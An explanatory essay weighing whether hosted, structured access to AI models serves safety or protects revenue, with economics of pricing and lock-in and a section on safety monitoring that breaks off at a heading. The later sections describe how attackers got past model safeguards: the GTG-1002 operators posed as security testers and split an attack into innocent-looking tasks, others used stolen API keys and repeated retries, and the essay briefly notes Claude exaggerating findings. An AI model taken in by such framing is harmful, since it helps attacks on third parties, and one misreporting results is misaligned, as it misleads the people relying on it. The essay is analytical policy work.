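# Is Structured AI Access a Safety Practice or a Commercial Moat?

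## What is structured access, and what is the dispute about?

Structured access lets people use an artificial intelligence (AI) model without giving them the model itself. Users reach it through an interface controlled by the developer, who limits what they can do there and stops them from copying or altering the system. Most of the strongest models reach the public in roughly this form. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that in October 2026 the top eight models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, were all closed, and that the models anyone can download trailed them by a few months.

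Developers of closed models say structured access protects against misuse because they can watch how people use a model that runs on their own servers, patch it, and switch it off. Critics see it as a commercial moat, a lasting barrier that protects a company's profits from rivals. Structured access can be both, and much of the dispute comes from people treating evidence for one as evidence against the other.

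### Weights, hosting and downloads

A trained language model is, in practice, a large file of billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers. To run the model, someone has to load the file onto suitable hardware, where a program uses the weights to turn a request into a reply. Anyone with both the file and the hardware can run the model and can also train it further to change its behavior.

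A developer who wants others to use the model can publish the file, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone may download, run and modify it. Or the developer can keep the file and run the model on its own or a partner's servers, which is called hosted-only deployment. Private users then type into a website or an app. Businesses mostly use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the hosted model and receive its answers, usually for a fee per unit of text. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

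"Open-weight" and "open-source" have slightly different meanings. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that a fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others could build something similar from scratch. The weights matter most in the dispute about access because they are enough to run and change the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, screens requests for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons and can close an account. A downloaded open-weight model has no such screening, and nobody can recall it. But it usually costs less, and its user can run it on private machines and retrain it for a special purpose.

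A company can release some models openly and restrict access to others. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its best systems behind an API, as NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out.

### Shevlane's definition

The term "structured access" comes from *Structured Access* (2022), a chapter by Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford. AI researchers were then debating "publication norms", or which models, code and findings a laboratory should publish. Shevlane thought this question too narrow. A model is information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building, and to laboratories that print DNA to order, which screen each order so that customers can get DNA for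 research but not for making a bioweapon.

He defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. It is meant to prevent the user from doing harm with the system, deliberately or not, and from getting around that limit by modifying or reproducing the system. Each of these two aims has its own set of controls.

Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and with which capabilities. Some are built into the software, such as a second model that filters the first one's outputs, and others are procedural. A developer who does not want a language model to make medical diagnoses could remove medical text from its training data (a software control) or vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses (a procedural one). OpenAI sorted applications of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into those it considered generally safe (such as extracting keywords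 from a passage), those it forbade (such as spam), and those it judged case by case (such as writing social media posts). Because every request passed through its servers, OpenAI could check whether customers followed the rules and could change the rules later.

Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls. A user with the weights can retrain the model to remove a safeguard, and one with the training code and data can build a version without it. So the developer keeps the weights, code and data secret and defends its servers against theft. It may also cap each customer's requests, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train a new model on them, a technique called distillation.

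Safety and commercial purposes are hardest to separate in this second set of controls. A cap that keeps criminals from cloning the model also stops competitors. Shevlane requires, for safety, the same barrier that a company would want around its product anyway. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for a general audience, he noted that laboratories, especially industrial ones, may also keep models private to maintain a competitive edge. He also anticipated the complaint that structured access centralises power in developers with something to sell, and answered that governments or independent bodies could take part in the decisions.

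Shevlane does not count OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, as structured access. OpenAI trained the model in several sizes and at first released only the smaller ones, believing they would be less useful for things like fake news. But limiting size is a crude way to prevent misuse, because a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks. Anyone who downloaded one of the small models could also alter it at will. OpenAI had practised "selective disclosure", choosing which information to release, but had no control over what people then did with it.

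He doubts that selective disclosure can work well for a technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of know-how enables only the good ones. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could then either do nothing with it or find replacement code online and use it without restriction. Recipients can also pass information on, and the giver cannot take it back.

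Structured access is therefore possible without hosting, and hosting is possible without structured access. Shevlane allows for structured access to software on the user's own machine, through licence keys or encrypted weights, though he calls this an uphill struggle and treats the cloud as the natural setting. The more important case here is a company that hosts its model, sells access to anyone and screens nothing. It has kept its weights secret but has no use controls, so by this definition it does not practise structured access. We can infer little about safety from the fact that a model is closed unless we also know how the developer uses the control it has kept.

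### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI is the best-documented case, and its people gave both kinds of reason, in writing, from early on.

The oldest document is an email of 2 January 2016 from Ilya Sutskever to Elon Musk, both founders of OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit a few weeks old. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, had written to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and had pointed to a blog post on the subject. Sutskever summarised the post's argument for Musk. If AI at some point improves very suddenly (a "hard takeoff") and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open",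 and that everyone should enjoy the benefits but OpenAI need not share the science. Musk replied "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the thread, which is now part of the court record in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Sutskever added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Contrary to the usual picture, self-interest was a reason to stay open in 2016, since openness attracted staff, while the argument for closing was about safety.

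OpenAI itself published the email in March 2024, in the post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), to answer Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyers had alleged that the company had become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name (Fortune, 2024). In the body of the post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. The fuller thread still supports OpenAI on one point, which is that the safety argument for closing is older than any product. OpenAI announced its profit-making arm only in March 2019, according to the timeline in a second post, published in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). But Sutskever was writing about sharing research and did not mention hosting. According to the same timeline, the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, so a commercial motive that was absent in January 2016 could have arisen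 well before OpenAI had anything to sell.

In June 2020, OpenAI opened its API to a first group of customers. In the questions and answers published with the launch, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the models. First, selling the technology would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except big companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller firms could use an API. Third, the API made it easier to respond to misuse, because OpenAI could not predict what people would do with the models and could not adjust access after an open-source release if harmful applications emerged.

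The second reason explains why OpenAI should offer an API, but not why it should withhold the weights, since small firms that cannot run the model are no worse off if others can. The decision to withhold therefore rests on the first reason, which is commercial, and the third, which is about safety. OpenAI linked the two by saying that the revenue would fund its safety work. That may well have been true, but we cannot tell from a list of reasons how much each one counted.

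OpenAI's stated policies supported the third reason. The company reviewed every application before its developer could launch it, asking how open-ended the product was, how the developer would deal with misuse and who the end users were. It also promised to cut off customers who used the models for harassment, spam or covert political campaigning. These are use controls in Shevlane's sense. Shevlane, who named and recommended structured access, treats GPT-3 as an early example of it, but he writes that the arrangement was "partly motivated by commercial factors" as well as by the fear of mass-produced disinformation.

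In March 2023, OpenAI went further and released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. *GPT-4 Technical Report* cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reasons. This was a decision about disclosure, since OpenAI could have hosted GPT-4 in the same way and still published its size. The passage is therefore good evidence of how the company thought about secrecy, but only indirect evidence of its reasons for hosting.

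A day after the launch, Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told The Verge that, of the two grounds, safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to make, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become the stronger reason as models grew more powerful and could do more harm, and thought that within a few years everyone would see open-sourcing AI as unwise. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong", but granted that the opposing view had merit, since more people studying the models would learn more about them.

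Executives seldom rank their motives in public, and this ranking went against the company's image, so it is more believable than a bare mention of safety would be. But it is one man's judgement about one model's technical details in 2023, and it doesn't establish why OpenAI or anyone else restricts a much more capable model in 2026.

### Three claims in one word

By 2026 the charge that structured access is a commercial moat had become blunt. In *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, the software developer Tom Bedor (2026) paraphrases the big laboratories' case and adds his own translation in brackets, turning "responsible gatekeepers" into "toll collectors" and trusted users into the most profitable customers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains more mildly that the heads of closed laboratories call their open competitors inherently risky.

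People who call structured access a moat may be making one or more of three claims: that the company's motive for restricting access is profit, that the restriction has the effect of protecting the company from rivals, and that the safety justification for it fails. People tend to conflate these claims, but any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

Take a company that hosts a model with a talent for finding security flaws in software, and that screens its users.

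- Its managers care only about money. A dozen competitors host equally good models, screen just as strictly and charge little more than their running costs. The motive is profit, but the restriction protects no profits, and the safety case can stand, because criminals cannot get hold of any of these models.
- Its managers care only about safety and would publish the weights tomorrow if they thought it harmless. Nobody else has a comparable model. The restriction now shields the company from rivals although no one there wanted it to, and the safety case can again stand.
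- The managers are just as sincere, but somebody else has put an equally capable model online for free. Criminals download that one, so the company's screening prevents next to nothing and the safety case fails. Customers can download it too, so the company has no shield, and profit was never the point.

The last case depends on what researchers call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Documents about a company's intentions cannot establish this risk. The emails, the 2020 launch notice and the 2023 interview are all evidence about motive. Evidence of the effect has to come from prices, customers and competitors, while the justification depends on what an attacker could do with the weights that they cannot do already.

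The same caution applies to the companies on the other side. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, urged American policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run downloaded models. Meta, which also signed, makes its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it little and undercuts rivals that charge for theirs. These interests are a good reason to check the companies' arguments closely, though they don't show that the arguments are wrong.

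## How does keeping a model hosted protect a company's revenue?

A company that hosts its model and keeps the weights private is the only seller of that model. If it licenses a cloud company to sell the model too, it sets the terms. This position is valuable because most of a model's cost comes before the first sale.

### Training costs and running costs

Training a model is a single large expense. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, collects estimates of $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. He also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that models then in development would cost about $1 billion. Once the model is trained, each answer takes only some electricity and a little processor time. The developer has to recover the cost of training by charging more for answers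 than they cost to produce.

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a short word. In November 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens sent to GPT-5 and $10 per million it wrote in reply, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $1 billion training a model that costs $2 per million tokens to run. If it charges a flat $10 per million, it keeps $8 and recovers the $1 billion after selling 125 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights, any company with suitable hardware can sell the same model for $2.50 and make a profit, because it pays the same $2 to run the model and has no training costs to recover. The developer has to match that price or lose its customers. At $2.50, it keeps 50 cents per million and needs to sell 2,000 trillion tokens to recover the $1 billion,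 sixteen times as many as before.

A lower price would attract more use, but probably not enough. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that when a company hosting a model cuts its price by 1 percent, its sales of that model rise by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. If this held for such a large cut, use would grow a little more than fourfold, and the developer would have to share the growth with the other hosts. For scale, the same paper puts the year's traffic for all models at just over 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account.

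OpenRouter publishes the price of every model it lists, so we can check whether other hosts sell a model once its weights are public. In 2025, Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts selling DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory, and competing on price and speed. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five outlets offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee competition, though. Demirer and colleagues counted 137 open models with a single host in late 2025 and only 14 with ten or more. Hosts compete to sell models that many people want, which is presumably the kind of model a developer hopes to make when it spends $1 billion.

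This protection comes entirely from withholding the weights. A company that screened nobody would enjoy it in full. Limits on distillation strengthen it.

Keeping a model hosted offers limited protection, because it cannot stop somebody else from training an equally good one. Grogan argues that expensive training was therefore never a lasting moat. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which he puts on a par with OpenAI's o1 and which reportedly cost under $6 million to train. His paper is a polemic, and he treats many unsettled questions as settled, but Nagle and Yue's measurements partly support him. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model in the first half of 2024 and 13 weeks a year later.

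Closed models keep selling after open ones have caught up, and Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale. Customers must therefore be staying for some reason besides a lead in test scores. If they left as soon as somebody matched the model, the developer in the example would have 13 weeks to sell its 125 trillion tokens, or nearly 10 trillion a week.

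### How customers come to depend on a model

One way hosting may protect revenue is through lock-in, where a customer depends on one supplier because switching would be costly. A programmer can point the software at a different API in an afternoon, but the customer would also have to rework everything it has built around the old model's behavior.

Prompts are the clearest example of what a company has to redo when it switches models. A company that uses a model to answer customers' emails writes long instructions for it, then tests and revises them until the model works reliably. Another model responds differently to the same instructions. It may break a rule that the first one followed, or format its answers in a way that the next program can't process, so the company has to test and rewrite again. The tools around the model, such as the programs that let it search a database or file a report,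 also need testing and rewriting, especially if they rely on features that only one supplier offers.

After a year with one family of models, staff have also learned which tasks they can trust the models with and which mistakes to look for. Much of this knowledge isn't written down, and some of it is useless with another model.

Stored data can make a supplier harder to leave. A company that keeps its files and past conversations on the supplier's servers has to move them before it can switch. If it has paid to have a hosted model trained further on its own examples, it usually cannot take that model with it, because the supplier keeps the weights. A contract that gives a discount for a promised volume makes it expensive to use a second supplier. A customer may also value having a large company to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

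Only some of this dependence comes from hosting. Prompts tuned to an open-weight model are just as hard to move to a different model, and staff get used to open models too. But a customer who depends on an open model can change hosts and keep the model, so no single company can raise the price, whereas a customer who depends on a hosted-only model also depends on its owner. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights named avoiding lock-in as one of the benefits. Open weights do reduce lock-in to a supplier, but they do much less to reduce lock-in to a model.

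### A model of price and openness

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how lock-in should affect a developer's decision to be open or closed. In the version dated November 2026, the model has two periods and three firms. The incumbent is a developer that already sells an AI model. The deployer adapts the AI model into an application for the public, as Cursor does with its programming tool. The entrant is a rival developer whose product arrives in the second period.

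In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee per unit of use and a level of openness. Openness here is a sliding scale that covers everything the incumbent makes available to help others adapt its product, from documentation and tools to usage rights and the weights. The deployer then decides how much work to put into adaptation, and the public uses the application in proportion to that work. In the second period, both developers make an offer and the deployer picks one.

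Adapting the model by an amount Q costs the deployer cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a constant and η is the incumbent's openness. The same amount of adaptation therefore costs less when the incumbent is more open.

- Whatever the incumbent published also helps the deployer adapt the entrant's product. The cost of switching to the entrant is therefore divided by 1 + η.
- The deployer's experience helps it carry on with the incumbent. The cost of staying is divided by 1 + kQ, where Q is the first period's work and k measures how much the deployer learns that it cannot use elsewhere.

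In the second period, both developers charge the low fee and open up fully because there is no third period to protect. The deployer's choice therefore depends on the two factors. The deployer stays with the incumbent if its private experience (kQ) is worth at least as much as what the incumbent has given to everyone (η).

This leaves the incumbent with three sensible strategies, which the paper calls Harvest, Defend and Dominate, and the best one depends on k. When experience matters little, the incumbent does best to publish everything, charge the high fee and let the customer leave (Harvest), because keeping the customer would mean publishing almost nothing, which would reduce sales now. When experience matters more, the incumbent keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to make leaving unattractive (Defend). When it matters a great deal, the incumbent switches to the low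 fee so that the deployer uses the product heavily and becomes attached to it, and the incumbent can then be fairly open again without losing the customer (Dominate). The table applies the paper's formulas to the values behind several of its illustrations: revenue of 5 per unit of use, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, c equal to 1, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy | First-period fee | Openness | First-period adaptation (Q) | Choice in second period |
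|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Entrant |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Incumbent |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Incumbent |

In the Defend strategy, the incumbent withholds information only because publishing it would help customers leave, which makes the strategy purely a commercial moat. The Dominate strategy is harder to recognise from outside because the incumbent looks cheap and generous while customers grow more dependent on it.

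A law that forces full openness can, surprisingly, lower total welfare, a result Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. Under Defend such a law helps, since it removes a restriction and leaves the fee unchanged. Under Dominate it removes the incumbent's reason for charging a low fee, which was an investment in a customer who would stay. With full openness the customer will leave anyway, so the incumbent charges the high fee while it can. In the last row of the table, the law raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.5 but raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period adaptation falls from 5.4 to 3.1. In the second period the deployer gains from an entrant that is easier to adapt, but this gain is smaller than the earlier loss, and total welfare drops by about 3 percent.

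With these values the trap is small. According to the formulas, the change from Defend to Dominate occurs at a k of about 0.24, but the law lowers welfare only above about 0.257, and the analysis stops at 0.267, beyond which its assumptions no longer hold. Below 0.257 the law either helps or makes no difference. Xu and colleagues also find that the trap can disappear if the deployer can reuse part of its experience with the entrant's product. Opponents of mandatory openness can cite the paper to argue that a mandate may backfire, but not that it usually would.

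The result assumes that both AI models are equally capable and that there is one entrant, whose fee is fixed at the low level. It also assumes that the deployer plans its adaptation work one period at a time and ignores the lock-in it is building up. The most important assumption for the dispute about hosting is that nobody else sells the incumbent's product. Under Harvest, the incumbent publishes everything and still collects the high fee, which would be very difficult if it faced competing hosts like the 16 that serve DeepSeek-V3. The paper therefore isolates lock-in and leaves out the competition between hosts in the $2.50 example.

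The analysis by Xu and colleagues also leaves out the risk that users will misuse the weights and harm people outside the market. It measures welfare as the firms' profits plus the benefit to users. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation would have to include safety. Their work can show when a restriction is profitable, but not whether it is justified.

It is also hard to infer a company's strategy from its behavior. The paper cites Meta's change of course in 2026, when it released a new model without downloadable weights, as the kind of decision that makes the question worth asking. But according to the paper, differences in quality or marketing can produce the same prices and customer loyalty as lock-in. Researchers could test for lock-in directly by giving application teams different amounts of practice with one supplier's model, then comparing what it costs them to adapt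 that model and a rival's to a new task.

### Prices and market shares in 2025

In 2025, closed models cost more than open models of similar quality but still kept their customers, as we would expect if hosting works as a moat.

Nagle and Yue tracked prices and use on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. The average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Open models scored about 90 percent as high on GPQA, yet closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens and took 96 percent of the revenue. In a separate study of a longer run of OpenRouter data, Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same score on an index of several tests, and consistently handled less than 30 percent of tokens. A later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, for the Journal of Economic Perspectives,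 gives the same price gap.

It is less clear how much of the gap is due to exclusive selling. Nagle and Yue attribute most of it to competition among hosts. The price of an open model with a dozen hosts is a fair guide to what that model costs to run, but not to what Anthropic or OpenAI spend on running theirs, which would cost more if they are bigger. Among open models, those with more hosts tend to be cheaper, but the correlation is fairly weak (−0.23).

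Price changes are better evidence. Demirer and colleagues calculated how often a host changes its price for a model in a given week, giving more weight to heavily used models. The rate was 10.5 percent for open models and 0.9 percent for closed ones. Laboratories also often price a new closed model about the same as the one it replaces. Sellers would struggle to keep prices this stable if competitors could undercut them on the same product.

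A moat can protect closed models as a group without protecting each company that makes them. At different times in 2025, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic, and a leading model typically stayed in first place for only a few months. The closed laboratories were taking customers from one another with better models, while cheaper open models gained far fewer customers than their test scores would suggest.

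### Why customers paid more

Nagle and Yue estimated how much this reluctance costs customers. For each closed model in use on OpenRouter in the summer of 2025, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a given test, and they found many. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for instance, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both science questions and programming at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 had far more use. They calculated that switching in every such case would have cut average prices by about 70 percent and, scaled up to the whole market for API access, saved customers roughly $24.8 billion in 2025.

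This figure reflects every reason customers preferred the more expensive model, and lock-in is only one possible reason. Nagle and Yue list others but can't separate them with their data. Tests may miss qualities that matter in daily work, such as reliability. Customers may distrust Chinese models, which made up most of the strongest open ones, or may want an established company to hold responsible. Some may not know that a better and cheaper model exists. When customers pay more for reliability, the developer earns the extra revenue through quality rather than lock-in. The figure is also rough because it is scaled up from OpenRouter, which carries about 1 percent of the market, on the assumption that the rest behaves the same way.

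Evidence on switching between models is mixed. In *Demand for LLMs*, an early study of the OpenRouter data, Fradkin (2025) found that many applications use several models at once. Demirer and colleagues built on that study and also had records of individual firms from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share of those firms using more than one model rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. But most firms using several models still sent over 90 percent of their traffic to one, which looks more like experimentation than keeping a second supplier ready.

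The Azure records are an imperfect measure of how many suppliers a firm uses. A firm with several models may still have one supplier, because the models can come from the same company. Azure also did not yet sell Anthropic's models in the period studied, so a firm that bought GPT from Azure and Claude from Amazon would have appeared to use only GPT.

A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series drew its traffic mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' sales. Lock-in to a model family would produce this pattern, but so would a group of customers, many of them programmers, who think Claude is the best tool for their work. Demirer and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

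### The shift in 2026

The 2025 pattern did not last. Dawn reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in OpenRouter's traffic fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June 2026, and that DeepSeek took a clear lead. In a June 2026 snapshot by the investor Tunguz, open-weight models had 69.1 percent of the tokens he could classify as open-weight or closed.

Dawn's report links growing interest in open models to rising bills for closed ones and to US government restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. The restrictions came in June, so they can explain only the very end of the decline. Price and better open models are more likely causes of the rest. Oren Michels, head of the software company Barndoor AI, told the newspaper that a year and a half earlier a large company might have said it had bought Anthropic or OpenAI, but now "no one buys only one".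 This is one executive's impression, and the Azure figures from a year earlier are a reason to ask how evenly such companies divide their traffic.

So the lock-in on OpenRouter was weak enough for a large part of the traffic to move within six months. That counts against the strongest version of the moat argument, in which customers of a hosted model cannot leave. But the closed laboratories did not necessarily lose revenue in proportion. If closed models carried 30.9 percent of the tokens at the average prices of summer 2025, they would still have collected about 78 percent of the revenue. A company's sales in a fast-growing marketplace can also rise while its share shrinks.

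OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Most are developers of apps and websites, many at young companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of the recent traffic in Demirer and colleagues' data. They chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models. The data exclude subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. The fall from 55 to 33 percent therefore reflects how quickly customers switch when switching is easy. A bank that has a contract with one supplier and has spent two years building its systems around that supplier's model may switch much more slowly or not at all.

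## What does hosting achieve for safety that released weights cannot?

Besides protecting revenue, hosting lets a developer take six safety measures that are impossible or unreliable once the weights are public. Most of them require money and staff, so a company can host a model and take almost none of them.

### The six safety functions

Companies usually screen requests with a second model, called a classifier, that reads inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Hosting ensures that requests pass through the classifier, but it doesn't ensure that the classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This is especially hard in computer security, where attackers and defenders ask the same questions. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people often have legitimate reasons to look for software flaws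 with a closed model, so a company that sees every request may still not recognise an attack.

Some misuse is visible only as a pattern, such as several accounts probing one victim or requests arriving faster than anyone could type them. To find such patterns, a company has to store usage records, link accounts to one another and employ investigators, so customers lose some privacy. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private use, with no data going back to the developer, among the benefits of open weights.

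A company that hosts its model can also ban users. To enforce a ban, it must require accounts and have some way to recognise a banned person who signs up under a new name. A ban achieves little if that person can get an equally good model elsewhere.

The developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards after release because everyone uses copies the developer controls. If someone finds a way around a filter, the developer can fix the filter for all customers at once. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it.

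A company that withdraws a model altogether needs the same control and must also be willing to lose the sales. Companies regularly retire hosted models, but Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a business practice and say it stops researchers from repeating earlier experiments.

Hosting keeps the weights from people who would train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which AISI notes is often easy to do. The company has to keep the weights secure. It also has to monitor any service that lets customers train the hosted model further, because that training can weaken refusals too.

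A company that hosts another developer's open model can also screen and ban users, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could coordinate with such hosts. Competition among hosts lowers prices, but it also means that a user turned away by one can try another. DeepSeek-V3 had 16 hosts in 2025, and anyone with enough hardware can run an open model without a host.

That leaves the model's own training, which has been a weak barrier in recent open models. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro's hacking skills, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped British and American government testers develop attacks without resistance.

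### Misuse that hosting exposed

In a March 2024 comment to the US government on open weights, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this if it had released the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without OpenAI's involvement.

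This is hard to dispute, since people can run released weights without an account that the company could close. But while it shows that OpenAI could cut the hackers off, it gives little indication of how much harm this prevented. In the same comment, OpenAI conceded that the difference in safeguards between open and hosted models had "limited consequences" at the time, because even its most capable models were not especially risky. The early evidence therefore concerns models that, by OpenAI's own account, did not yet need strong safeguards.

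Later cases involve more capable models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned many accounts for malicious cyber activity. It then studied the 832 it had enough detail on and used the results to update its classifiers. No developer could impose this kind of change to safeguards on a model that had already been downloaded.

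### GTG-1002

The espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 is the most instructive of these cases because it supports both sides. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work in between, at times performing several operations a second.

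The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. These tactics got the campaign past Claude's training and Anthropic's screening, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually flagged it because there was so much sustained activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers.

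Hosting let the developer notice the activity and close the accounts. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no developer could have done either, and the victims would have had to rely on their own defences.

On the other hand, hosting shortened this campaign but did not prevent it. The entire campaign took place on a hosted model with safeguards. By the time Anthropic acted, the group had stolen data, and there were signs that it had given other teams its access to victims' networks for later use. Banning an account does not remove an intruder from those networks.

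The attackers had a state's resources, yet they chose a model whose owner could watch them. The most likely reason is that no model they could run privately was as good, even though Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings and claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. If so, hosting exposes skilled attackers only while hosted models are clearly better than open ones.

### What the companies' own reports can establish

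Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes more cases that mix success and failure. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that works without Claude. Anthropic also banned a military researcher in China, who had been running a private model alongside Claude.

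In the weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the group, and adds that this shut down the whole operation. The claim of a complete shutdown is hard to reconcile with simulation software that runs offline. A ban removes the group's access to the hosted model, but how much this damages the operation depends on what else the group has.

Nearly all the evidence of this kind comes from companies describing their own work, and they have an interest in showing that monitoring catches people. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones, not typical ones. Nobody can count the attackers that monitoring missed, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the reports. For instance, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which could mean that their stricter safeguards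 worked or that someone got past them undetected.

The reports are still worth more than advertising, because they include failures that an advertisement would leave out. Outsiders can also confirm some of the facts. Anthropic had linked a Russian espionage group to a scheme to infect hotel guests' devices over Wi-Fi, and Microsoft published its own account of the scheme. Microsoft's account supports Anthropic's description of the attack, but not its claim to have stopped the group's work.

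### Stolen access and stolen weights

Attackers can get around a ban by using somebody else's account. API customers identify themselves with a key, which works like a password, and criminals collect keys that customers have carelessly left exposed in apps or public code. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who spent a month attacking European political parties and media using only stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' owners. The misuse then appears in the company's records under an innocent customer's account.

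Another group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It tried to reach an unreleased Claude model through businesses that work with AI developers. Anthropic says every attempt failed, but the group did obtain working keys for several providers' models from one of those businesses. Use controls can therefore fail if anyone who holds a key has weak security.

Theft of the weights would be much worse, because the thief could run the model without any of the six functions. In early 2023, Meta offered LLaMA only to approved researchers, but the weights were soon circulating on peer-to-peer networks. Kapoor and colleagues cite that release to show how hard it is to enforce limits on who may download a model. A developer that only hosts its model is in a stronger position because it doesn't send customers the weights, but it still has to defend its servers. *Examining Anthropic’s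 proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that withholding weights makes misuse harder for weaker attackers but does very little against one who can train or steal a model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

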